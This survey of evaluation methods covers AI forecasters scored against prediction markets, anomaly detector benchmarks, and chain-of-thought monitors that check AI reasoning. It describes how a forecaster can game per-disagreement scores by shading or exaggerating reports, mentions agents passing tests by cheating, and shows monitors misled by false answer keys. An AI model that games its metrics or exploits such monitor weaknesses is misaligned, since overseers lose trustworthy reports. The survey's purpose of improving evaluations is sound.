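A greater danger in tests on past events is that the forecaster may find the answer. Even one leaked result can produce a large and correct departure from the price, which raises the forecaster's blending weight. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. Removing the suspicious results hardly changed the system's Brier score on ForecastBench, but they did not report whether it changed the blending weight.

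Tao, Li and Fan (2026) show in *ForecastGym* how serious leaks can be. They saved what four search services returned while 150 market questions were open, then repeated the searches after the questions were settled. Even with date filters, the later results nearly stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

### TimeSeek

Where a forecaster departs from the market price can matter as much as how often it does so. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points between each market's opening and close. The models could search the web but could not see the price. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a Brier skill score of −0.068 against the market, so its error was 6.8% larger than the market's.

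Lee and colleagues grouped the cases by how uncertain the market was. They also looked separately at the 303 cases (40%) where Claude's forecast differed from the market price by more than 0.20.

| Market price | Claude's skill, all cases | Large disagreements | Won by Claude | Claude's skill on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up: 0.40–0.60 | +0.301 | 68 | 80.9% | +0.476 |
| Hard: 0.30–0.40 or 0.60–0.70 | +0.074 | 52 | 65.4% | +0.166 |
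| Medium: 0.10–0.30 or 0.70–0.90 | −0.188 | 102 | not reported | not reported |
| Easy: below 0.10 or above 0.90 | −0.692 | 81 | 19.8% | −0.720 |

Neither the price groups nor the disagreement cases depend on the outcome. Claude had a large advantage on toss-ups, where its departures from the market price were usually right, but the overall skill score does not show this.

The skill scores exaggerate the contrast between the groups, though, because they are relative to the market's error. A calibrated market has a Brier score of 0.0475 at a price of 0.95 and 0.25 at a price of 0.50. A skill of −0.692 at the first price would raise the Brier score by about 0.03 per forecast, while a skill of +0.301 at the second would lower it by about 0.08.

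The win rates also need to be compared with the price. In the hard group, the favourite costs 60 to 70 cents, so a forecaster with no information who always moved towards the favourite would win 60–70% of the time. Claude's 65.4% win rate is therefore weak evidence of skill by itself, and the positive skill score is better evidence.

The reverse applies to the easy markets. When the price is above 0.90 or below 0.10, Claude can differ from it by more than 0.20 only by giving the unlikely side a higher probability than the market does, and a contract on that side costs less than 10 cents. If a "win" means that Claude was closer to the outcome than the price was, the unlikely side won 19.8% of the time. Buying one contract on that side in every such case would have made an average of about 10 cents or more per contract, before trading costs.

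Claude could have been profitable here and still had a terrible skill score if its forecasts moved much too far from the market price. For example, if the unlikely side always cost 5 cents, Claude always gave it a 59% chance, and it won 19.8% of the time, Claude's skill would be about −0.73, close to the published figure. But w* would be about 0.27, so the right response would be to move about 27% of the way from the market price to Claude's forecast instead of ignoring the forecast.

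This is only an illustration, because the published results do not include the mean squared departure needed to calculate w*. The unlikely side may also have won so often because some thinly traded markets had bad prices. Half of the markets had a trading volume of $35,000 or less.

TimeSeek does not report confidence intervals. If the cases were independent, the 95% intervals for the win rates would be roughly 70–88% for toss-ups, 52–77% for hard markets and 13–30% for easy ones. The same market can appear up to five times, so the true uncertainty is greater, and the 16 wins in easy markets could come from a few surprising events.

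The missing results for the medium group are a serious gap because that group contains a third of the large disagreements. Claude's overall skill in the group was −0.188, so many of those disagreements probably went badly. Without the missing results, nobody can tell whether Claude's large disagreements with the market helped or hurt overall.

Claude's skill was also higher just after the markets opened (+0.167) than just before they closed (−0.829). Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect less information, so a model that searches the web can add more. The low score near the close also suggests that leaked answers were not widespread, because a model that could read the outcome would have done well then. Lee and colleagues propose training a system to decide whether to trust the model or the market. That system would need testing on new markets, because the groups where Claude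 did well are known only from these 150.

### Newer models against the market

Claude Opus 4.5 is now an old model, and newer ones score closer to the market, but the results still depend heavily on the test. In the study by Gu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the other leading configurations beat the market's Brier score by only 0.003 to 0.008.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. On 54 questions linked to Polymarket, the leading agents matched the market when they could search for information. The best three were slightly ahead, but with so few questions that lead could easily be luck. Without search, all eight did worse than the market.

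Market prices still outperformed the models in two papers from November 2026. Tao and colleagues gave every model the same saved search results, and every model had a worse Brier score than the market price. Where the models were furthest behind, missing public information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the information they had, so a model that searches better might narrow it. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) also found that market probabilities outperformed both its own specially trained model and larger models such as GPT-5.5.

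A forecaster can score about as well as the market because it rarely departs from the market price. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), the market had a Brier score of 0.469 over 104 matches, and the best of four AI agents had 0.471. The agents could search the web, and their probabilities stayed close to the market's. Such agents may be good forecasters, but someone who already has the odds learns almost nothing from their forecasts.

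On average, the best recent models are about as accurate as prediction markets and close to the best human forecasters, and no model has a clear lead across different tests. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the margin was far too small to be statistically significant. Because these averages are so close, the blending weight is more informative than average accuracy.

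### How a score per disagreement can be gamed

Forecasters ranked by their mean Brier gain per disagreement case can raise that mean by hiding what they know.

Suppose two markets are both priced at 0.50, and a disagreement means a departure of more than 0.20. The forecaster believes that the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.95. It can report both honestly or shade the first to 0.60, which is too close to the price to count as a disagreement. The expected Brier gains, by the forecaster's own beliefs, are:

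| | Honest reports | First report shaded to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| First market | 0.0625 | 0.0400 (not a disagreement) |
| Second market | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |
| Mean per disagreement | 0.1325 | 0.2025 |
| Total over both markets | 0.2650 | 0.2425 |

Shading one forecast toward the market price raises the forecaster's mean score per disagreement by about half, even though it makes the forecasts less useful. The mean rises because the forecaster has dropped a good disagreement that scored lower than the other one. The total score over both markets falls, as it should.

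Adding up the gains over the disagreement cases instead of averaging them creates the opposite incentive. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.65, an honest report does not count as a disagreement and scores zero. Exaggerating to 0.71 makes it count and has an expected gain of 0.15² − 0.06² = 0.0189.

The betting return is no safer as a score, because it is proportional to the reported departure from the price. A forecaster who believes 0.60 when the price is 0.50 expects a return of 0.02 from reporting 0.60 and 0.10 from reporting certainty. Dividing by the money bet, as Gu and colleagues do, removes the benefit of exaggerating every departure by the same factor, but a forecaster can still raise its score by betting only on its best cases.

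Win rate is the easiest measure to game. At a market price of 0.90, a forecaster with no information beyond that price can report 0.99 and expect to win 90% of the time.

Evaluators should rank forecasters by their total Brier gain over a list of questions and forecast times fixed in advance. Every case on the list counts, whether or not the forecaster departs from the price, so honest reports have the best expected total. The mean over all cases gives the same ranking.

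A breakdown of that total should give the number of disagreements, their share of the total gain and the blending weight with a confidence interval. The same figures for groups defined in advance, such as price ranges or time left until the market closes, can show where the forecaster helps. The breakdown should include every group, even those where the forecaster did badly.

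## Scoring anomaly detectors on what a simple rule misses

Anomaly detectors look for rare departures from normal behaviour, such as a failing pump or a fraudulent payment. In data recorded over time, anomalies are moments or stretches whose patterns deviate significantly from the norm (Park and Kang, 2026, *PaAno*). Because real anomalies are scarce, detectors often learn from normal data alone, then give each new moment an anomaly score.

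The natural baseline is a simple rule, such as an alarm that goes off when a sensor leaves its usual range. A plant probably has such alarms already, so the main reason to add a complex detector is to catch what they miss. For years, published average scores were a poor measure of whether detectors did this, because a simple rule could easily catch many of the test anomalies and a popular scoring method gave high scores to random guesses.

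### Benchmarks that one line of code could solve

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) tried to solve popular benchmarks with a single line of basic code. A typical line flags any point where the value jumps by more than a set amount. In the widely cited Yahoo benchmark, such lines solved 316 of 367 series (86.1%), which was competitive with most published results.

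Wu and Keogh searched for the best constants separately for each series, so their one-liners could not be used as ready-made detectors. But if one line of code can separate the anomalies from the rest of a series, a complex model's success on that series is no evidence that the complexity was needed. They also found labelling errors. One Yahoo series contains two almost identical sudden drops, but only one is labelled an anomaly.

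### Point adjustment

Under point adjustment, a whole anomaly counts as found if the detector flags at least one moment in it. The reasoning is that one alert may be enough for an operator to act. Researchers then usually calculate F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct):

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose a machine runs for 1,000 minutes and is faulty for 100 minutes in a row. A random detector flags 2% of all minutes, so it hits 2 faulty minutes and raises 18 false alarms. A real detector hits 60 faulty minutes and raises 30 false alarms. Point adjustment raises the hits to 100 for both and leaves the false alarms as they were:

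| | F1 | F1 after point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Random detector | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Real detector | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The random detector now ranks first. It has an 87% chance of hitting a 100-minute fault at least once, and a higher chance for longer faults.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) showed that this happens on real benchmarks. After point adjustment, random scores beat all seven published models tested on four of five datasets. The exception was a dataset of server measurements with much shorter anomalies. On WADI, a water distribution testbed, random scores had an adjusted F1 of 0.965, compared with 0.855 for the best published model. Without the adjustment, the F1 for random scores was 0.109.

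Kim and colleagues also tested a simple baseline that used the size of the sensor readings as the anomaly score, with no learning. On four of the five datasets, most of the published models had a lower unadjusted F1 than this baseline.

Researchers have since proposed several replacements for point adjustment. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them with random detectors on 250 series with one anomaly each. All the replacements were reasonably hard to inflate with a single random attempt, but some can still be inflated by trying many random detectors and reporting only the best. A random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's AUROC on 4% of the series with one attempt, 25% with the best of ten and 60% with the best of 41. The AUROC of a random score varies widely when a series has only one anomaly, so the best of many attempts can be high. The area under the precision-recall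 curve was much harder to inflate this way. Affiliation F1, a lenient variant of F1, was the easiest to inflate. The best of three random attempts came within 10% of the best real detector on about a quarter of the series, and the best of 41 did so on 98%.

### A check for extreme values

Simple rules remain competitive on broader benchmarks too. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) tested a method called Quantiles, which scores each case by the share of its features that fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the training data. On ADBench, a collection of 57 datasets, Quantiles ranked second of five methods by average AUROC rank, behind a recent deep learning method. The differences between Quantiles and the other methods were not statistically significant.

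If normal points form a ring, a point in the empty centre is clearly anomalous, but Quantiles gives it a score of zero because both of its coordinates are ordinary. The average rank does not reveal this weakness.

Röchner and colleagues propose testing detectors within "scenarios", groups of applications that share the properties that matter for choosing a method, such as the type of anomaly, the type of data and whether the detector must work in real time. They consider the objection that this would fragment the field and let researchers pick a niche where their own method performs best. They respond that the scenario should determine the objectives, not the algorithm, and that each scenario should cover a minimum number of applications. They accept that comparisons across scenarios would become harder.

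One objective they suggest is to find varied anomalies instead of many copies of the same one. A study of accounting data shows how much this can matter. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five types of anomaly in a client's ledger of about 280,000 entries and looked at the 100 entries that each detector ranked as most suspicious. For three detectors, an average of 98 of the 100 were anomalies, but at least 95.8 of those were postings to accounts never used before. An auditor reading the list would learn almost nothing about the other four types.

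Gronewald and colleagues therefore limit the credit for each type to its fair share of the list, which here is 20 entries if every type has at least 20 anomalies. A list with 96 anomalies of one type and 2 of another gets credit for 22. A nearest-neighbour detector that found only a third as many anomalies scored higher on this measure, at least 0.284 against at most 0.226, because the anomalies it found were more varied.

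### The difficulty split

If the simple rule is already in place, evaluators can also group anomalies by whether the rule catches them. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, did this for their detector, LatAD, on three industrial testbeds that researchers had deliberately attacked. WADI distributes water, SWaT treats it, and HAI simulates several linked industrial processes. The split works as follows:

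1. Cut the sensor record into overlapping windows of 60 time steps. A window counts as an attack window if more than 5% of its steps fall within an attack.
2. Rescale each channel (a sensor or control signal) by its mean and standard deviation in normal training data.
3. Average each channel over the window. The rule's score is the largest of these averages, ignoring the sign.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the rule's scores on normal training windows, so that about 1% of them exceed it.
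5. Call the attack windows above the threshold easy and the rest difficult.
6. Calculate every detector's AUROC on the easy, difficult and combined attack windows, each time against all the normal windows.

The same design can test monitors that read an AI model's reasoning, with a check of the final answer as the rule.

WADI had 56 attack windows, of which 19 were difficult. HAI had 652, with 167 difficult, and SWaT had 182, with 38 difficult. These are the AUROCs:

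| | WADI: all | WADI: difficult | HAI: all | HAI: difficult | SWaT: all | SWaT: difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.558 | 0.307 | 0.806 | 0.340 | 0.988 | 0.943 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.726 | 0.677 | 0.844 | 0.627 | 0.959 | 0.853 |
| Autoencoder | 0.743 | 0.425 | 0.923 | 0.757 | 0.987 | 0.939 |
| USAD | 0.700 | 0.305 | 0.843 | 0.477 | 0.972 | 0.867 |
| TranAD | 0.717 | 0.325 | 0.834 | 0.444 | 0.972 | 0.867 |
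| LatAD | 0.862 | 0.796 | 0.949 | 0.849 | 0.993 | 0.969 |

Because the normal windows are always the same, the overall AUROC is an average of the easy and difficult ones, weighted by the number of attack windows in each group. On HAI, this gives:

- USAD: (485 × 0.969 + 167 × 0.477) / 652 = 0.843
- Isolation Forest: (485 × 0.919 + 167 × 0.627) / 652 = 0.844

USAD, a deep learning detector, and Isolation Forest, an older and simpler method, perform similarly overall, but USAD is better on attacks that the rule already catches, while Isolation Forest is better on those the rule misses. A plant that already has range alarms would benefit more from Isolation Forest.

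LatAD also had the best overall AUROC on all three testbeds, so the split was not needed to pick the winner. But it changed the order of the other detectors. On WADI, the autoencoder came second overall, while Isolation Forest came second on difficult windows.

The performance of USAD and TranAD drops sharply on the difficult windows of WADI and HAI. Both are neural networks that learn to reconstruct normal data and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly. Apartsin and Aperstein argue that a flexible network can also reconstruct combinations of readings that never occur in normal operation. To test this, they created 1,000 improbable windows by averaging pairs of normal WADI windows from different operating states. An autoencoder reconstructed these artificial windows even better than real normal ones. LatAD instead estimates how probable a window is under normal operation,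 both for the whole plant and for groups of related channels. This kind of estimate separated the artificial windows fairly well (AUROC 0.72).

LatAD's lead is more certain on some testbeds than on others. On HAI, the 167 difficult windows come from 26 attacks, and LatAD led the autoencoder by 0.09 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). On WADI, the interval for its lead over Isolation Forest just includes zero. SWaT's 38 difficult windows all come from one attack, so they provide very little evidence about other attacks. The team also developed part of LatAD on these three testbeds and acknowledges that the method needs testing on new ones.

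AUROC may also make the practical gain look larger than it is. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, the best F1 on HAI's difficult windows was 0.364 for LatAD and 0.340 for the autoencoder. An F1 of 0.364 could mean that a detector catches 36% of the difficult windows and 64% of its alarms are false.

### Comparisons the split cannot make

The rule must do badly on the difficult windows because those windows are defined by its failures. Its recall on them is zero at the chosen threshold. LatAD's score of 0.796 against the rule's 0.307 on WADI's difficult windows is therefore no evidence that LatAD is the better detector. The overall scores, 0.862 against 0.558, are a fair comparison.

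The split also penalises detectors that resemble the rule. Suppose the rule catches 60 of 100 attacks, and so do detectors A and B:

| | Caught by both the detector and the rule | Caught by the detector alone | Recall on the rule's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 54 | 6 | 15% |
| Detector B | 36 | 24 | 60% |

B is the better addition to the rule, and the split correctly ranks it higher. As replacements for the rule, A and B are equally good, since each catches 60 attacks. The rule's misses contain only half of the disagreements about attacks. The other half are attacks that the rule catches and the new detector misses, which also matter to anyone planning to remove the rule.

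Simple detectors can be hard to replace. In a public set of synthetic accounts, Gronewald and colleagues found that two detectors that examine each field separately had low precision, but caught at least one example of each of the eight anomaly types in their top 1,386 entries. The nearest-neighbour detector found the most anomalies in its top 1,000 entries, but did not find any of one type until rank 4,641.

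Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar bias in tests of language models. They removed the questions that one model found easy and tested 18 models on the rest. The ranking generally changed depending on which model was used as the filter, and models built on the same base as the filter did especially badly. Stronger filters also pushed scores closer to chance. On one dataset, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. When scores are this close together, small random differences can change the ranking.

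### Why normal cases must stay in the test

Apartsin and Aperstein keep all the normal windows in every comparison, so a detector cannot score well by flagging everything.

Keeping them also reveals a problem with the rule on WADI. Every easy window exceeds the threshold by definition, yet the rule's AUROC on WADI's easy windows is only 0.687. A random normal window therefore scores at least as high as a random easy one at least 31% of the time, so at least 31% of the normal test windows must exceed the threshold too. In the training data, only about 1% did. An alarm with that many false positives would not be much use to an operator. Normal readings must have shifted between training and testing, and the recalibration of one sensor may have contributed.

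On WADI, USAD and TranAD have AUROCs of 0.305 and 0.325, well below chance, so they usually score normal windows as more anomalous than difficult attacks. A detector that reacts to unusual readings will do this if many normal windows are out of range and all the difficult attacks are within it. This probably explains part of the large drop in their scores.

If the rule will stay in place, its false alarms will occur with or without a new detector. An evaluator could therefore report a second AUROC that uses only the normal windows the rule doesn't flag. Recall and false alarms on those windows would then measure what the new detector adds.

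### Changing the rule and the threshold

The results may depend on which rule defines the split. Apartsin and Aperstein checked this with a stricter rule that uses six statistics for each channel, including the minimum, maximum and variability, instead of only the mean. This reduced the number of difficult windows in HAI from 167 to 110. LatAD still came first on HAI, but its AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.675, and the runner-up was now a linear method with 0.622. On WADI, LatAD lost its lead to Isolation Forest, which scored 0.710 to LatAD's 0.697.

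They also defined a "double-hard" subset of attack windows that two simple methods miss. The first is the original rule. The second predicts each channel from the others with a linear formula and flags windows where the predictions are far off. These are the AUROCs on that subset:

| | WADI (11 windows) | HAI (84 windows) | SWaT (18 windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0.599 | 0.635 | 0.789 |
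| Autoencoder | 0.336 | 0.730 | 0.890 |
| USAD | 0.258 | 0.442 | 0.780 |
| TranAD | 0.272 | 0.418 | 0.777 |
| LatAD | 0.728 | 0.819 | 0.936 |

LatAD leads on all three datasets, but only the HAI result has good statistical support, because the WADI windows come from five attacks and the SWaT windows from one.

The threshold matters as well, and the study used only the 99th percentile. On SWaT, the rule's AUROC is 0.943 even on the windows it misses, so it ranks most of them above nearly all normal windows. Many of these "difficult" windows would count as easy under a slightly lower threshold, which would also add some false alarms. An evaluator could repeat the split at several percentiles to see whether the detectors' ranking holds.

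A more sensitive rule may leave no difficult anomalies. Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, examined eight benchmarks, including SWaT and WADI. In all 373 anomalies that lasted at least ten time steps, at least one channel was at some moment more than three standard deviations from its recent normal average. Even with thresholds of up to ten standard deviations, at most 34 anomalies showed a change in the relationships between channels without a deviation in any single channel.

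This is consistent with the LatAD results, because a single extreme reading during a long attack satisfies the test used by Pinet and colleagues, while the LatAD rule averages over each short window. They also applied their test only to labelled anomalies, so it does not show how often normal operation would trigger it. But whether an anomaly is "difficult" does depend on the rule and threshold, so evaluators should choose a rule that users already have or could easily install.

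Labelling errors also tend to make up a larger share of a rule's misses than of all labelled anomalies. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labelled anomalies are really normal, and the rule catches 80% of the 980 real ones but none of the 20. The errors are 2% of the labelled anomalies but 9% of the misses (20 of 216). In the LatAD study, a window could count as an attack with only 4 of its 60 steps under attack, and Apartsin and Aperstein note that some of WADI's difficult windows at the edges of attacks show almost no sign of a fault. Phang and colleagues' filtered tests likewise contained more questions on which human annotators disagreed. Selecting such cases creates further problems when people do the rating.

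Evaluators with the list can examine these cases directly. Pinet and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming an improvement over an earlier detector show which anomalies the new one finds that the earlier one missed, instead of reporting only a higher average.

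## Scoring reasoning monitors where the final answer reveals nothing

Language models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard problem. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads this reasoning and flags faults in order to catch failures that the result alone would not reveal, such as an agent passing a set of tests by cheating. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents works partly this way.

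To test a monitor, evaluators need reasoning with known faults, and many get it from benchmarks with answer keys. Some also give the monitor the key, so it can find many of the faulty solutions just by checking whether the final answer matches.

### A test on 237 physics solutions

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a monitor's score comes from the answer key. They chose 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a solution in numbered steps, with no planted errors. Each of the 237 solutions received two separate labels, one for whether the final answer was right and one for the first step that stated something false.

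Eight monitors, ranging from the small Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, then looked for the first false step. Each did this once with only the problem and the solution, and once with the reference answer as well. The prompt described that answer as known to be correct, but warned that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step.

The monitors' mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 without the answer to 0.796 with it, and was 0.712 when the prompt described the answer as unverified. The table shows where the rise came from. The recall figures are derived from the published averages.

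| | Solutions | Measure | Without the answer | With the answer | Effect on balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no error | 130 | Specificity | 0.655 | 0.757 | +0.051 |
| Wrong answer | 83 | Recall | about 0.65 | about 0.95 | +0.116 |
| Right answer, with an error | 24 | Recall | 0.52 | 0.44 | −0.009 |

With the key, recall rose by 0.299 on the solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions where the answer gives no clue to the error, it changed by −0.083, with a 95% interval from −0.196 to +0.030. The key may have slightly reduced recall there or made no difference, and any benefit was probably small. All eight monitors improved more on the solutions with wrong answers than on these 24.

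Now consider a rule that reads no reasoning at all and flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the key. It catches all 83 wrong answers, misses all 24 hidden errors and raises no false alarms:

- Recall: 83 / (83 + 24) = 0.776
- Specificity: 130 / 130 = 1
- Balanced accuracy: (0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888

This is well above the monitors' average of 0.796 with the same information, and also above the 0.844 that the best monitor, Claude Fable 5, achieved without the answer.

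The answer key also made weak and strong monitors look alike. With the key, Qwen3-32B caught 96.2% of the solutions with wrong answers and Claude Fable 5 caught 98.8%, but Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy without it was 0.528, barely better than chance. An evaluator who saw only the two catch rates might choose Qwen3-32B because it is cheaper.

A more informative comparison uses only the 154 solutions with a right answer. The answer-comparing rule passes all of them, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. The monitors averaged 0.586 without the answer key and 0.597 with it, so they had some ability to check an argument, but the key hardly improved that ability. Knowing that the answer was right mostly made them more likely to pass a solution, which reduced both false alarms on sound solutions and the number of hidden errors they caught.

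The key did help monitors locate errors. They identified the exact first false step in 26.1% of the 107 faulty solutions without it and 37.9% with it. But they also flagged a step after the first error more often, in 34.7% of faulty solutions with the key compared with 20.9% without it. This is consistent with their working backwards from the wrong conclusion, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

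### Swapping the certified answer

Solutions with wrong answers might contain more obvious errors than the other 24. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues tested seven of the monitors on the same solutions, changing only the answer that the prompt certified as correct.

First, they took 82 of the solutions with wrong answers and certified each solution's wrong conclusion as correct. The share that monitors flagged was 0.659 lower (95% interval 0.602 to 0.711) than when the true answer was certified. It was also 0.389 lower than when monitors saw no answer, so the false certification made monitors miss errors they could otherwise find.

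The researchers then took 50 sound solutions and, for each one, certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points (interval 45.1 to 69.9). In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor reported an error in a middle step of the reasoning rather than in the conclusion. Someone reading those reports would think the monitor had found a mistake in the physics.

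Relying on the certificate is reasonable to some extent. Of all 237 solutions, 45% contained an error, but only 16% of those with a right answer did, so a monitor that trusts the certificate should be less suspicious when the solution's answer matches it. But that does not justify withdrawing a correct diagnosis. In 177 cases, a monitor had identified the exact first false step without seeing any answer. Monitors passed the solution in only 2 of these cases when the true answer was certified, but in 98 when the wrong conclusion was certified.

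Stronger monitors also missed more errors when the answer key was wrong. Without a key, Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions, but it flagged only 19% when the key matched the wrong conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%.

Answer keys can also be wrong by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. They used corrected answers in their experiments, but an evaluator who trusted the benchmark would have marked some wrong conclusions as correct.

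An earlier study with the same lead author found a similar effect in marking. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers to physics questions, then averaged their marks. The average gap from the human mark was 12.7% of the available marks when the models had no reference solution, 8.3% when they had a correct one and 31.6% when they had a false one.

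Models do not always defer to the key, however. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers in tests of factual knowledge and found that AI judges often rejected answers that matched the new references, apparently because those answers conflicted with the judges' own knowledge. Monitors may defer most on questions they cannot easily answer themselves, which are also the questions where people would most want their help.

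### The weight of 24 cases

The result on hidden errors rests on only 24 solutions, so each one changes a monitor's recall by about 4 percentage points. The labels are also uncertain. Two AI models labelled all 237 solutions through a structured debate, and physicists labelled 174 of them. The two sets of labels agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time. When both marked a first false step, the steps matched only 51% of the time. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and those decisions determined the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions with hidden errors.

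The people and models that set the reference standard also had access to the right answers, so they could have overlooked subtle errors in solutions with correct final answers, for the same reason the monitors did.

Most of the 24 errors had little effect. Eight were in lines of reasoning that were abandoned or corrected later in the solution, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not change the result. Someone who only wants to know whether the conclusion is supported might not mind a monitor that misses these errors. But recall fell in each of these groups when the answer was supplied, so the finding does not depend on a single kind of harmless error.

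Only two solutions reached the right answer through an argument that failed to support it. In one, the question asked which acoustic properties of a violin change when a mute is fitted, and whether the last one in the list, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. The model argued that an amplitude would go down, which was the wrong quantity, but the frequency also goes down, so its answer was correct.

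None of the errors was deliberate, so the study does not estimate how well monitors would detect a model that was trying to hide something. Its swapping experiment is more reliable than the result for the 24, because the main comparison depends only on whether final answers were right, and the two sets of labels agreed on that 95.6% of the time.

A larger test of AI verifiers had similar results. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts label 2,530 solutions to university-level science and engineering problems. All the verifiers received the reference answer. Eight of them were 71–82% accurate overall, but only 5–46% accurate on "lucky guesses", where a flawed derivation leads to the right answer. CompassVerifier scored lowest on these, but it was built to compare final answers, so it was partly being judged on a task it was not designed for.

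PRIME is also harder than an ordinary sample because Wang and colleagues kept only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B gave mixed verdicts over eight attempts. Even so, that model scored highest of the eight verifiers on lucky guesses. Overall accuracy ranked the four general-purpose verifiers in the same order as their scores on lucky guesses, so it would have been enough for choosing among them. But it would not have shown that even the best of them missed more than half of the lucky guesses.

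### Naming the shortcut

Before testing a monitor, an evaluator should work out the cheapest rule that could score well with the information the monitor receives. For a reasoning monitor with an answer key, the rule is to compare answers. For a monitor of coding agents, it might be to check whether the tests passed. The evaluator can then:

1. Run the shortcut on the same cases and report its score beside the monitor's.
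2. Report the monitor's recall separately on the bad cases that the shortcut misses.
3. Report specificity on the harmless cases that the shortcut also passes.
4. Repeat the test without the information that makes the shortcut possible.

In the physics study, the second and third steps amount to scoring only the 154 solutions with right answers. This works well for yes-or-no verdicts, but it would not fairly score probabilities stated by a monitor without the answer key, because the selection uses information the monitor lacked.

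Yeadon and colleagues recommend testing the monitor without the answer, reporting how often it finds the right step, and swapping the certified answer. The swap takes little work because it needs no new solutions. If changing only the certified answer reverses many verdicts, the monitor's score reflects reliance on that answer as well as checking of the reasoning.

Testing without the answer is also closer to real use, where there may be no answer key. A monitor that has to stop an agent partway through a task doesn't have the agent's conclusion either. When the eight monitors saw the physics solutions one step at a time, their mean balanced accuracy was 0.614, and they correctly identified the first false step in only 19.6% of faulty solutions. In this format they could also raise a false alarm at every step, so the missing conclusion may not be the only reason they did worse.

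Cases that defeat the shortcut can be hard to find, but evaluators can make them. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) takes visual reasoning questions that models reliably answer correctly and inserts one error into the reasoning while keeping the final answer right. This can produce many cases with known errors, each paired with a clean version. Yeadon and colleagues avoided planted errors because these may not resemble the errors models make naturally. An evaluator could use planted errors to get a large sample and a smaller set of natural errors to check that the results carry over.

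### OpenAI's measure of monitorability

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) rejects accuracy and F1 for comparing how easy different models are to monitor, because both metrics depend on the share of bad cases and some models misbehave more often than others. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) show in *Performance metrics in machine learning* that, with recall fixed at 0.8 and specificity at 0.9, F1 falls from 0.842 when half the cases are bad to 0.016 when one in a thousand is, while accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.90. A model could therefore have a lower F1, and seem harder to monitor, just because it misbehaved less.

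OpenAI instead multiplies recall by specificity, and calls the result g-mean² because it is the square of their geometric mean. Like balanced accuracy, it does not change with the share of bad cases as long as recall and specificity stay the same, but only g-mean² gives zero to a monitor that flags everything or nothing. The rule needs the answer key, but the three monitors worked without it. The g-mean² results for the physics solutions are as follows.

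| | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 | 0.26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 | 0.70 |
| Answer-comparing rule | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.888 | 0.78 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged nearly everything, which g-mean² penalises far more heavily than balanced accuracy does. But the answer-comparing rule still ranks first. The rule's g-mean² drops to zero only when the evaluator restricts the test to solutions with correct answers.

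Many monitorability tests plant a hint in the question and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the model's answer. The evaluator cannot tell which answers the hint caused, because the model would sometimes have given the hinted answer anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains how OpenAI's measure accounts for this. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. At least 30 of every 50 hinted answers, or 60%, are due to the hint. A monitor that flags 45% of the hinted answers gets an adjusted recall of 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, out of a maximum of 1.

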